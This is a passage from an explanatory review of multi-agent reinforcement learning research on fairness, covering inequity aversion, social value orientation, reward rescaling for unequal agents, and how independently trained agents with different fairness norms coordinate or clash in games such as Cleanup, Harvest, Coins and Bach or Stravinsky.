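The agents with estimated rewards produced 40% more than those that read the true ones. Their worst-off agent got 252 apples, more than twice as many as the worst-off agent in the other group and close to the 271 each would have received in an equal split. Agents that valued each other's gains produced the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the worst-off agent got nothing.

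The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards seem to have done better because they credited the cleaners with future apples, not because they had less information. Without this look-ahead, they produced only about half as much, less than the agents with true rewards. Agents with true rewards and strong guilt stopped eating altogether because every apple put them ahead of the cleaners, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak penalty for them.

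The look-ahead failed when each agent could see only a small window around itself, as in the original Cleanup experiment. Inequity-averse agents that used it with estimated rewards earned nothing. Their estimates were still almost perfectly correlated with the true rewards, but the agents misjudged how valuable the others' positions were and reacted to gaps that didn't exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also reduced their total from 573 to zero.

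Mohamed and colleagues avoided this collapse with a second method, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates to adjust how strongly the agent reinforces each action. When agents valued others' gains instead of equality, this method still produced about 1,280 apples under the restricted view.

Estimating others' rewards from one's own experience works best when every agent gets the same reward for the same event. Mohamed and colleagues also trained groups in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2. The others had no way to know this and counted those apples as 1. The worst-off agent still did better with these estimates than with true rewards (224 compared with 117), but no method made the agents share according to how much they valued apples. All five agents could collect apples equally well. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines the further problems that comparing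 payoffs causes when some agents can earn more than others.

Inequity aversion also did badly in Harvest in these experiments. With seven agents and true rewards, the average group total was −1,935, which implies at least 38 fines per episode. The average varied enormously between runs, so a few bouts of retaliatory fining probably account for most of the loss. Agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead averaged 271, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but the worst-off agent's earnings fell from 28 to almost nothing.

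These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier success of a single envious agent in Harvest. The experiments differed in group size, learning algorithm and length of training, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters. At the least, the earlier result seems sensitive to the experimental setup.

### Rotating the costly role

In Cleanup, agents can share the work within an episode. Mohamed and colleagues also used Escape Room, a game in which the agents can be treated equally only over many episodes. Five agents each choose whether to pull a lever, stand at a door or stay put. Pulling the lever costs 1, and if at least three agents pull it in the same step, each agent at the door earns 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. The best total is 17, when two agents earn 10 each and three lose 1 each.

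Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Several kinds of agents with social preferences reached the best total reward, including inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead. But the same three agents took the loss in every episode, so the worst-off agent always ended with −1.

To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger, a running average of what every agent has earned over roughly the last 100 episodes. If an agent is ahead of the others in its own ledger, its gains count for less when it learns, which makes going to the door less attractive. The ledger takes effect only after the group has begun to cooperate. If it applied from the start, it would discount the gains of the first agent to earn anything and prevent cooperation from developing.

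In inequity-averse groups with estimated rewards, the ledger raised the worst-off agent's average from −1 to 1.27 per episode, and every agent had a net gain in all eight runs. The group's total fell by nearly a quarter, to about 13.1. Perfect turn-taking would have kept the total at 17 and given each agent 3.4.

The agents lost the difference because they shared the role without coordinating. With five agents, each one pulled the lever in the first step about 35% of the time. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull with probability

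10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18,

and the observed frequency was also 0.18. Usually, too few agents pulled and the door stayed shut, or too many did and the group paid for nothing.

In further tests with agents that valued each other's gains, Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents better information about past earnings. They let the agents see their standing in the ledger while choosing, and replaced the private ledgers with a shared one based on true rewards. Neither change made much difference. The agents already had a good idea of who had been giving up reward, but they had no signal, such as a rota or a shared coin flip, for deciding who should do so next.

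## What goes wrong when agents with unequal opportunities are rewarded for equality

Most of the agents in Cleanup and Harvest had equal opportunities, so a lasting gap in earnings usually meant somebody was free riding. When some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour, a gap is not evidence that anyone has done wrong. Envy and guilt still penalize the gap, and a poorer agent may be able to reduce its penalty by harming a partner that is cooperating fully.

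Suppose ten agents play Harvest and each eats one apple every ten steps, slowly enough for the apples to grow back. An apple is worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. With the settings that *Fairness over Equality* used for this game (α = 3, and running rewards that fade by about 11% per step), a poorer agent earns 0.05 per step on average and loses about 1.5 per step to envy. It can shrink that penalty by eating apples it should leave. It can also zap a richer agent, which in this version removes the target from the game for 25 steps. If the target would have eaten two or three apples in that time, the zap reduces the poorer agent's total envy penalty by about 10, which is 20 times the reward it gets from an apple.

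### Social value orientation

*Fairness over Equality* also tested a second way of rewarding equality. In psychology, social value orientation is a person's tendency to divide resources in a certain way between themselves and others, as Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define it. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a reward for learning agents. Each agent computes an angle from its own reward and the average reward of the others,

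θ = arctan(others' average / own reward),

and learns from

u = r − w · |θ* − θ|,

where r is its own reward, θ* is the target angle and w is the weight of the penalty. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it earns nothing while they earn something. A target of 45° therefore rewards equality. In the Harvest example, a poorer agent's angle is about 65° and a richer agent's about 32°, so both kinds miss the target although all of them are behaving well.

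Some researchers, including Wei and colleagues, also use the name for a weighted sum of an agent's own and others' rewards. An agent with that function never gains by lowering someone else's reward, whereas an agent with a target angle of 45° gains by doing so whenever the others earn more than it does.

Rewarding equality in this way did little for cooperation even when opportunities were equal. In a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, McKee and colleagues found that groups with a 45° target had almost equal earnings (0.97, where 1 is complete equality) but earned a total of 666, only slightly more than the 588 earned by selfish groups. Groups with a 90° target earned 1,553, most of which went to a few agents. In Cleanup, the 45° groups earned almost nothing.

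### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, one colour for each agent. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone. *Fairness over Equality* introduced two unequal versions of Coins and two of Harvest.

| Game | Agents | Difference |
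|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One low-reward, one high-reward | A coin is worth 0.5 or 1.5. A stolen coin costs the low-reward agent 1 and the high-reward agent 3 |
| Coins, biased spawning | One standard, one spawn-biased | After the spawn-biased agent steals a coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five low-reward, five high-reward | An apple is worth 0.5 or 1.5 |
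| Harvest, unequal zaps | Five standard, five wide-zap | Wide-zap agents have a larger beam |

The researchers trained some agents with no social preference, some with envy and guilt, and some with a 45° social value orientation. They ran each experiment ten times.

Selfish agents failed in all four games. In Coins with unequal rewards, they took every coin they could reach and averaged zero. In Harvest with unequal rewards, they overharvested, and the low-reward agents zapped more than the high-reward ones.

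Envy and guilt made this Harvest game less equal. The low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected all the remaining apples. *Fairness over Equality* attributes this to the large penalty the low-reward agents received for falling behind. But that penalty gave them a reason to collect apples. By the formula, an apple would have reduced a motionless low-reward agent's envy penalty by nearly 8 units, on top of the 0.5 the apple was worth. The agents more likely failed to learn this, because a large penalty at every step makes it hard to detect the effect of any single action.

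Agents with social value orientation behaved as the mechanism predicts, and they earned more than the envious agents. Both types zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so the low-reward agents must have been aiming at them. In some prisoner's dilemmas played by people, low earners also cooperated less than high earners, though the difference was much less consistent.

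The effects were milder in the other games. In both versions of Coins, envy and guilt produced some cooperation, although less reliably for the high-reward agent. In Harvest with unequal zaps, envy and guilt raised everyone's earnings but widened the gap between standard and wide-zap agents.

### Comparing each agent with its own range

*Fairness over Equality* proposes a remedy, which is to judge how well each agent is doing by its own standards. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has a previous conviction and so serves five extra years in every outcome. The last column shows where each result falls between that player's worst outcome (0) and best outcome (1).

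| Outcome | Years in prison (player 1, player 2) | Position in own range |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 1, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only player 1 informs | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Only player 2 informs | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Both inform | 2, 7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If each year served counts as a payoff of −1 and the players compare these payoffs directly, player 2 is behind in every outcome. Whatever player 1 does, informing saves player 2 a year and narrows the gap by three years. It is therefore worth 1 + 3α to player 2, who gains more from informing the more envious they are. Player 1 is always ahead and will keep quiet if β exceeds 1/3, because informing saves them a year but widens the gap by three. Player 1 then serves three years out of guilt towards player 2, who has informed on them.

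To rescale a payoff, subtract the player's lowest payoff and divide by the range. Player 2's payoffs run from −8 to −5, so six years becomes (−6 + 8)/3 = 0.67, the same position as player 1's one year. If both keep quiet, player 2 now has nothing to envy, and informing would put player 2 ahead by 1. The temptation remains, because *Fairness over Equality* rescales only the comparison and leaves each agent's own reward unchanged. Player 2 still saves a year by informing on a quiet partner, and so keeps quiet only if β is at least 1. (Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit on β doesn't apply here, since β now multiplies a gap in positions instead of payoffs.)

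A learning agent doesn't know its best and worst outcomes in advance. It uses the lowest and highest running rewards it has had so far:

position = (current − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

The method also multiplies each agent's envy and guilt, or its weight w, by a number φ that the designer chooses for that type of agent. This is meant to give stronger social preferences to agents whose actions affect the others more. Its other change is to let agents work with local information. Each agent reads the positions of the agents it can see and, for the rest, copies the most recent estimate held by a visible neighbour. Agents then don't need constant access to everyone's rewards, but the method relies on them reporting their positions honestly.

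With all three changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins under inequity aversion, and did so faster. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents kept eating, and under social value orientation they no longer singled out the high-reward agents. Cooperation also emerged sooner in Coins with biased spawning, and the gap between the two types of agent closed in Harvest with unequal zaps.

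The researchers tested the three changes only together, but some details of the games narrow down which of them caused the improvement. Each agent in Coins can see the whole map, so passing on estimates can't have mattered there, and the improvement must come from the rescaling, the weights or both. In Harvest with unequal zaps, the two types had similar ranges of running rewards, so rescaling can't have done much to correct comparisons between them. The researchers also checked the older methods' settings on the equal versions of the games, whereas they chose φ separately for each type of agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning.

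### Rescaling is also a fairness rule

Rescaling changes which outcomes count as fair. In the asymmetric concert game, it turns Bach's payoffs of (4, 1) into positions of (1, 0.5) and Stravinsky's (2, 2) into (0.5, 1), so Stravinsky is no longer the equal outcome. Rescaling has the same effect as doubling player 2's payoffs, and an egalitarian would object to both for the same reason.

Whether to rescale is a clear case of the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues describe. The extra five years in prison may seem irrelevant if they punish an earlier crime. If they resulted from a judge's mistake, player 2 could reasonably want player 1 to take that into account. The rescaled numbers would be the same in both cases.

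In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) take the opposite view of unequal opportunities. In their version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green and one is red. They argue that the green agent should let the red agent have some green coins, even though the pair earns the most when each takes only its own colour.

Equalizing the agents' earnings this way reduces their combined total. Over 16 coins, the green agent would earn 15 and the red agent 1. Each green coin that the red agent takes gives it 1 but reduces the green agent's earnings by 3, 1 for the lost coin and 2 for the penalty. After 3.5 such coins, each agent has 4.5, and their combined total has fallen from 16 to 9. *Fairness over Equality* would count the red agent's theft as defection, but Kim and Sycara treat it as the fair outcome. Their method led the two agents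 to almost identical earnings.

Rescaling might not stop the red agent from looking badly off with its one coin, either. It corrects for differences in what a coin is worth, but here the agents differ in how often they get one. The red agent's running reward would jump when it found a coin and then stay near the bottom of its range for a long time.

Kim and Sycara also tested ordinary inequity aversion in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where some agents always started closer to the apples. In Harvest, it produced the most equal earnings of the seven methods they compared, but the agents earned little. In Cleanup, the agents failed to learn effectively. The formula in the paper compares rewards step by step instead of using running rewards, which may explain part of the failure.

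A different way to compare unequal agents is to take the logarithm of each payoff. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each agent the log of its own payoff plus a weight *a* times the logs of the others' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma if

a ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S),

where T, R and S stand for the same payoffs as before. If T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, the weight must be at least 0.26. Tripling one player's payoffs leaves these ratios unchanged, so an agent that earns three times as much per apple causes no difficulty, and no agent gains by lowering another's payoff. But logs don't remove a fixed disadvantage such as the five extra years, because adding the same amount to every payoff does change the ratios.

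### An agent that has always done badly

The prisoner's dilemma example uses the best and worst results the game allows, but the learning agents use the best and worst results they have had so far. The two can be very different if others have kept an agent from doing well.

Suppose an agent's partner always reaches the apples first, so the agent's running reward has never risen above 0.2. If it is at 0.2 now, its position is 1, the highest possible. The partner's running reward has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 5, so its position is 0.5. The partner is earning 25 times as much but counts as worse off. The deprived agent therefore receives a guilt penalty for being ahead, and the partner has a reason to zap it. An agent that has never earned anything has no position, because the formula divides by its range, which is zero.

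*Fairness over Equality* reports that the ranges settled quickly in training and clearly reflected the difference in rewards. That is reassuring for these games, because the agents took mostly random actions early on and so had a chance to experience good and bad results. It is little evidence about an agent that joins an established group in which others already control the resources. A designer could avoid the problem by calculating the range from the rules of the game, but that is rarely possible outside simple games.

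A moving range also makes the reward harder to learn from. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that rewards based on an agent's history break the standard theory's assumption that the same action in the same situation has the same expected reward. They name the rescaled method as an example, though the objection also applies to ordinary running rewards. Wei and colleagues add that agents that compare past rewards respond to the rewards they received instead of the rewards they could expect, which causes problems in games with a lot of chance.

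### Who sets the weights

*Fairness over Equality* uses values of φ from 4 to 13.5 for inequity aversion. Its stated principle is that agents with more influence or inherent advantages should have stronger social preferences, so in Harvest, high-reward and wide-zap agents get 6 and the others get 4.

In Coins, the agent with more influence is the one with less advantage. With unequal rewards, the low-reward agent does three times as much damage when it steals a coin, but its φ is 4 and the high-reward agent's is 12. With biased spawning, the spawn-biased agent's thefts have the larger effect, but its φ is 8 and the standard agent's is 13.5. The weights seem to follow advantage, since the spawn-biased agent earns less than the standard one when both are selfish. But it isn't always obvious beforehand which agent has the advantage. In Kim and Sycara's game, selfish training left the green agent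 worse off than the red one, possibly because the green agent had so many coins to lose.

*Fairness over Equality* has the designer choose φ to suit the environment and leaves learning the weights to future work. This can work when one designer controls every agent. But if two companies each set φ for their own agent, both have a reason to choose a low value and let the other's agent make the concessions.

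Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues derive the weights from expected returns instead. Their method divides each agent's contribution to the group's objective by its expected return raised to a power *k*. If *k* is 1, an agent with an expected return of 50 counts three times as much as one with an expected return of 150. If *k* is 0, all agents count equally, and as *k* becomes very large, only the worst-off agent matters. The designer no longer has to judge each agent's advantage but still has to choose *k*, and every agent has to pursue the same group objective.

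Another option is to let a third party set the terms. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) added a principal to a coin game between two agents of different ability. The principal offers both agents the same share of whatever they collect and keeps the rest, without knowing how able they are. When the principal was rewarded only for its own earnings, the total fell to 3.4. When it was also penalized for unequal wealth, the total was 45.5, divided almost evenly. The penalty included the principal's own wealth, because otherwise the principal could have avoided it by leaving both agents with nothing.

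This equality left the agents with less, because the principal took roughly a third of the total. The poorest party ended up with 14.7, whereas the poorer agent had 18.0 when there was no principal. Tłuczek and colleagues acknowledge that equalizing wealth may not reward differences in ability or effort.

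## Independently trained agents that follow different fairness rules

A designer who controls every agent in a game can give them all the same standard of fairness. But a company that trains an agent to negotiate for it controls only that agent, which has to deal with whatever standard the other side's designer chose.

Thomas Schelling described a human version of this problem in 1956. A board of directors authorizes an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house, and the board can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins, because the seller would only lose the sale by holding out for more. But if the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares trained agents to this buyer. Training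 commits an agent to a trade-off between its owner's interests and everyone else's, and two such commitments may be incompatible.

### Norms that include punishment

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* calls the people or companies that the agents act for "principals". Two principals train and deploy their agents without first agreeing on a welfare function.

Stastny and colleagues formalize a norm as a set of normative policies, a set of punishment policies, and a rule for each player for judging from the history of play whether someone has deviated. An agent complies with the norm if it follows a normative policy until the rule detects a deviation, and then follows a punishment policy. Two agents can therefore disagree about both what counts as acceptable behaviour and who deserves punishment.

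In the asymmetric concert game, where meeting at Bach gives payoffs of (4, 1) and meeting at Stravinsky gives (2, 2), a player who insists on a norm acts exactly like one who is punishing a breach of it. The worst player 1 can do to player 2 is to keep going to Bach, which limits player 2 to a payoff of 1, and the worst player 2 can do to player 1 is to keep going to Stravinsky. If each punishes the other for going to the wrong concert, both get nothing for as long as the punishment lasts.

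### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

The first of the two training methods in the study is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed in 2017. Their version always maximized the sum of the payoffs, but Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function. The method works as follows:

1. Train a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize the chosen welfare function. These are the cooperative policies.
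2. Train a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, compare the partner's reward from its actual action with the reward it would have got from the cooperative one. Add any gain to a running total.
4. When the total gets too high, punish the partner for long enough to outweigh the gain, then return to cooperating.

One of the welfare functions in the experiments is utilitarian. The other is inequity-averse:

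w = V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|.

V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected returns, and e₁ and e₂ are running rewards in which older rewards fade, like those of Hughes and colleagues. The function gives the pair a single score, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt function gives each player a separate utility. The score doesn't depend on who is ahead, so β here weights any gap, not only guilt. For a single round of the concert game, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky scores higher once β exceeds 1/3. If Bach were the only alternative to getting nothing, getting nothing would score higher once β exceeded 5/3.

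Stastny and colleagues chose these two functions mainly because standard reinforcement learning can maximize them, and they don't defend either as the right theory of fairness.

The second method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner also takes into account that its partner is learning and that its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. If each policy had a single adjustable number, θ₁ for player 1 and θ₂ for player 2, player 1's update would be

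θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where δ and η set the size of the steps. The first added term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy by how far player 1 can influence that change. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this can lead an agent to reward cooperation and punish defection, because its partner then learns to cooperate.

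### Results in the concert game

The March 2021 draft gives exact payoffs for the repeated concert game, averaged over 40 training runs or 40 pairings.

| Agents | Tested with | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Training partner | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | LOLA agent from another run | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Utilitarian tit-for-tat | Training partner | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Utilitarian tit-for-tat | Utilitarian from another run | 3.87 | 0.97 |
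| Inequity-averse tit-for-tat | Training partner | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Inequity-averse tit-for-tat | Inequity-averse from another run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Utilitarian tit-for-tat | Inequity-averse from another run | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with the same welfare function did almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. When a utilitarian agent played an inequity-averse one, both got nothing, whichever was player 1. They kept going to different concerts, and neither treated the other as a defector, because an agent that goes to a different concert from its partner gains nothing and so adds nothing to the running total.

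The LOLA agents coordinated well with their training partners but lost about half their payoffs when paired with agents from other runs, even though they had no stated disagreement about fairness. Nearly all the training pairs had settled on always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating, and the pattern varied from run to run. The cross-play payoffs are almost the same as the 1.33 and 0.67 expected in the equilibrium where each player randomizes independently, so the patterns learned in training hardly helped with agents from other runs.

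In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents from separate training runs all cooperated when paired. Agents also usually kept cooperating when paired across runs in the Coin Game, where cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone. Both games have only one obvious way to cooperate.

Cross-play can also fail because one agent is weak. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in pairings of language models of different sizes, a model with 8 billion parameters disrupted turn-taking in Bach or Stravinsky whenever it played. But that model had trouble with the game even when it played against a copy of itself, so its failures with other models are not good evidence of a norm conflict.

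### Mistaking a fairness rule for cheating

In the concert game, an agent cannot profit by deviating. Stastny and colleagues designed an asymmetric version of the Coin Game to study a temptation to defect and a dispute about fairness in the same game. Two coins appear on the map at a time. The players can collect the first, the cooperation coin, only by stepping on it together. The second, the disagreement coin, is red or blue, and only the player of that colour can collect it.

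The pair earns the most if they always go for the cooperation coin together, but one player then benefits more than the other. The utilitarian norm allows this inequality, while the inequity-averse norm lets the player who benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin without being punished.

The researchers scored each pair by how close it came to the best result under either welfare function. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible under at least one of the two functions. The score doesn't show which player did better.

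| | Player 2: utilitarian | Player 2: inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **Player 1: inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

When the two players held different norms, the score was either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which norm. This would be expected if player 2 benefits less from the cooperation coins. In that case, an inequity-averse player 2 takes a disagreement coin that it considers fair compensation. A utilitarian player 1 sees its partner gain by departing from the cooperative policy, counts that as defection and punishes it. The harshest punishment in this game is to wait instead of collecting coins, which leaves both players with nothing.

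If the players swap norms, player 2 never takes the compensation that player 1 would have allowed. Player 2 gains nothing from this restraint, so player 1 has nothing to punish.

Anna and Ben's claims on their €20 added up to €26. If they swapped rules, they would claim €10 and €4, leaving €6 unclaimed. Different norms are most dangerous when each side's norm entitles it to more than the other side's norm allows. Swapping rules doesn't help in the concert game, though.

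The tit-for-tat agents correctly detected when a partner departed from their norm, but they had no way to recognize that the partner was following a different one. This led to the same kind of damage that feuds did in human groups, but it did not require resentment.

The researchers compared only agents that had learned the intended norms. Utilitarian training in the concert game sometimes produced agents that went to Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. A designer can't always count on an agent to follow the fairness rule it was given. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) found that a language model aligned with one ethical framework didn't consistently get the highest score on that framework's own measure when it negotiated with another model.

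The results for LOLA in the asymmetric Coin Game are also less informative than those for tit-for-tat. Most LOLA agents reached roughly egalitarian outcomes, and the researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if their outcomes were slightly closer to the utilitarian one. The two groups hardly differed, so pairing agents from different groups did little additional damage.

### Agents that accept more than one norm

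Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version of tit-for-tat starts with one welfare function from a set of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again from the set. It punishes its partner only if the partner's behaviour fits none of these functions.

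In the concert game, these agents came close to the best attainable payoffs whenever their sets shared a welfare function. They failed to coordinate only when the sets didn't overlap.

Flexibility also helped in the asymmetric Coin Game. The worst pairing, a utilitarian player 1 with an inequity-averse player 2, scored 0.12. Making only player 2 flexible raised the score to 0.69, while making either player 1 or both players flexible raised it to 0.91.

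However, flexibility sometimes lowered the score slightly when the partners would have cooperated well without it. Two utilitarians scored 0.82, but a utilitarian player 1 with a flexible player 2 scored 0.69. A flexible agent may start with the wrong rule and get punished before it switches. Some of the smaller differences could also be noise.

How quickly two flexible agents agree depends on how they choose between norms. Suppose both players in the concert game accept both norms, and each picks one at random again after every mismatch. The table shows how many rounds they waste on average and how often they end up at Bach, which player 1 prefers.

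| Player 1 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky | Rounds wasted | Settle on Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 1.0 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 1.0 | 90% |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 4.6 | 50% |

An agent that strongly favours one norm loses nothing when its partner is even-handed. The pair settles on the agent's preferred norm nine times in ten, and they agree as quickly as if both were even-handed. If the two agents favour opposite norms equally strongly, neither gets its way more often than the other, and they waste more than four times as many rounds. This is still a small loss over a hundred rounds, but it would be serious if each failed round meant a lost contract or a collision.

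### Why a flexible agent can be exploited

If one agent accepts every welfare function and its partner accepts only its favourite, both will follow the partner's favourite. The March 2021 draft shows this with a simple protocol. Before the concert game, each player announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the two sets overlap, the players follow one chosen at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each follows its own default, which is utilitarian for player 1 and inequity-averse for player 2.

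| | Player 2 accepts only inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only utilitarian** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

It would be reasonable for both players to accept both functions, but this isn't an equilibrium. If player 2 is flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the utilitarian function. If player 1 is flexible, player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on the other function. If both insist, they get nothing. In the table's equilibria, one player insists and the other gives way. Each player prefers to be the one who insists, so choosing which functions to accept poses the same coordination problem as the concert game.

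The protocol is still an improvement. With these payoffs, a player gains from insisting only if it thinks the other will insist less than a third of the time. If each insists a third of the time, neither has a reason to change, and they fail to agree one time in nine. Player 1's expected payoff is then about 2.67 and player 2's is about 1.33, twice what they would expect if they chose concerts privately at random, without the announcements.

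Stastny and colleagues contrast this with a game in which both players get 1 for matching on either of two options. There, a player never loses by announcing that it accepts both. Flexibility hurts a player only when the players prefer different outcomes.

The finished paper gives a more general argument for a limit on what any agent can gain by insisting on its preferred norm. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium, and player 1 insists on the Bach norm while player 2 insists on the Stravinsky norm. Player 1's best response to the Stravinsky norm is to follow it too, which gives it 2 per round, so it can't get more than that. Likewise, player 2 can't get more than 1 per round against the Bach norm. These limits hold even with the best possible arrangements for handling disagreement, and in practice both players may get nothing.

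To do better than that against partners with several different norms, an agent has to adopt a policy that is no longer part of an equilibrium, which gives some partner a chance to exploit it. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. It remains even if the agents can talk to each other, because communication can reveal their disagreement but doesn't remove either side's reason to insist on its own norm. Hammond and colleagues similarly expect coordination failures between agents with the same goals to become less common as AI improves, but warn that conflicts between agents with different goals could get worse.

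Testing agents only with stubborn partners can hide this weakness. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes a version of Bach or Stravinsky with unfamiliar partners. Some always choose Bach, some always choose Stravinsky, and others switch after every two rounds. An agent can do well with all of them by adapting to each one, but a partner that had learned to hold out for its preferred choice whenever that worked would easily exploit the same agent.

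### Known rewards and a fixed list of norms

The tit-for-tat agents know exactly what every outcome is worth to their partner, both during and after training. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it much harder to tell a norm conflict from cheating. A partner that takes an extra coin could be correcting an inequality or simply taking more for itself, depending on how much it got from the other coins. The agent couldn't rely on asking, because a partner that would get more by appearing badly off has a reason to understate its rewards.

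*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tested language-model agents that had to learn the payoffs from noisy results. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, agents using the best of three methods played an equilibrium 78.6% of the time near the end of 200 rounds, while the unaided model never did. Agents can therefore reach an equilibrium without knowing the payoffs in advance. But the prompts also specified a cooperative pattern of play to aim for, and principals who disagree about fairness couldn't specify one for each other's agents.

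The other strong assumption is that the designer supplies a short list of welfare functions and that the partner's is on it. An agent with a longer list is more likely to share a norm with its partner but may take longer to find it. If two agents accept the same ten norms and pick at random after each mismatch, they will mismatch nine times on average before they agree. They can shorten the search by trying the most likely norms first, as Stastny and colleagues suggest, if they have some idea which those are.

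A longer list also makes it easier for a selfish partner to find a welfare function that happens to favour it. If the partner follows that function consistently, the flexible agent will treat its demands as principled. Requiring the function to be impartial would rule out only some of these demands.

Instead of using a list, an agent could try to infer its partner's norm from the partner's behaviour. Recent language models seem poor at this. *Reading the Room* (2026) put them in a debating community with invented rules about who could take part. The models failed to learn the rules, even though learning them would have improved their accuracy. They also copied other members' meaningless habits along with the rules, even when the experiment penalized unnecessary imitation. A model that can't tell a norm from a habit would have trouble deciding whether to tolerate or punish a partner's odd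 behaviour.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models from several companies in games where both players wanted the same result but could reach it by incompatible conventions. Some models wrongly assumed that their partner shared their convention. Among smaller models, more reasoning was associated with worse coordination, because the models more often imagined a shared convention that didn't exist. Coordination should be even harder when the players' interests also conflict.

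### When agents learn a convention together

Agents with different tastes can learn to make concessions if they train together long enough. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained 24 agents on a map with 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent got a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could change the colour of unripe berries, and berries ripened faster when more of the map had the same colour.

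All the agents therefore did best if the whole map was one colour, but they preferred different colours. With two groups and two colours, the game has the same strategic structure as Bach or Stravinsky. Recolouring berries took time that an agent could have spent eating, so each agent preferred to leave the work to others. Agents could also zap each other, which removed the target from the game for 200 steps.

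When every berry started out yellow, four groups with different favourite colours learned not to recolour the berries and ate as much as the map could provide. Creating a convention was much harder than keeping one. When the colours started out evenly mixed, four groups of equal size competed to plant their own colours, zapped each other more and ate less than agents who all had the same taste. Even agents with the same taste stopped recolouring when about 58% of the berries matched, because each then did better by eating and letting the others continue.

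A larger group could break the deadlock. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red and the other three groups had five, four and four members. Each group first planted its own colour. The blue group later began to plant red, and then the yellow group did too, although red berries were worth only half as much to them as their favourites.

Group size didn't always decide which colour the agents settled on. In other runs, a group of eight that cared much more about its favourite colour shifted the outcome towards that colour, despite facing a group of 16. When four groups were equal in size, making one colour brighter led the agents to settle on it, much as people settle on an option that stands out.

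The agents agreed more fully when the researchers disabled zapping. That fits the Coin Game result, where punishment did the most harm when the agents disagreed about what they were enforcing. But the comparison is loose, because zapping in the berry game wasn't tied to a norm and an agent could use it to get rid of a competitor for nearby berries.

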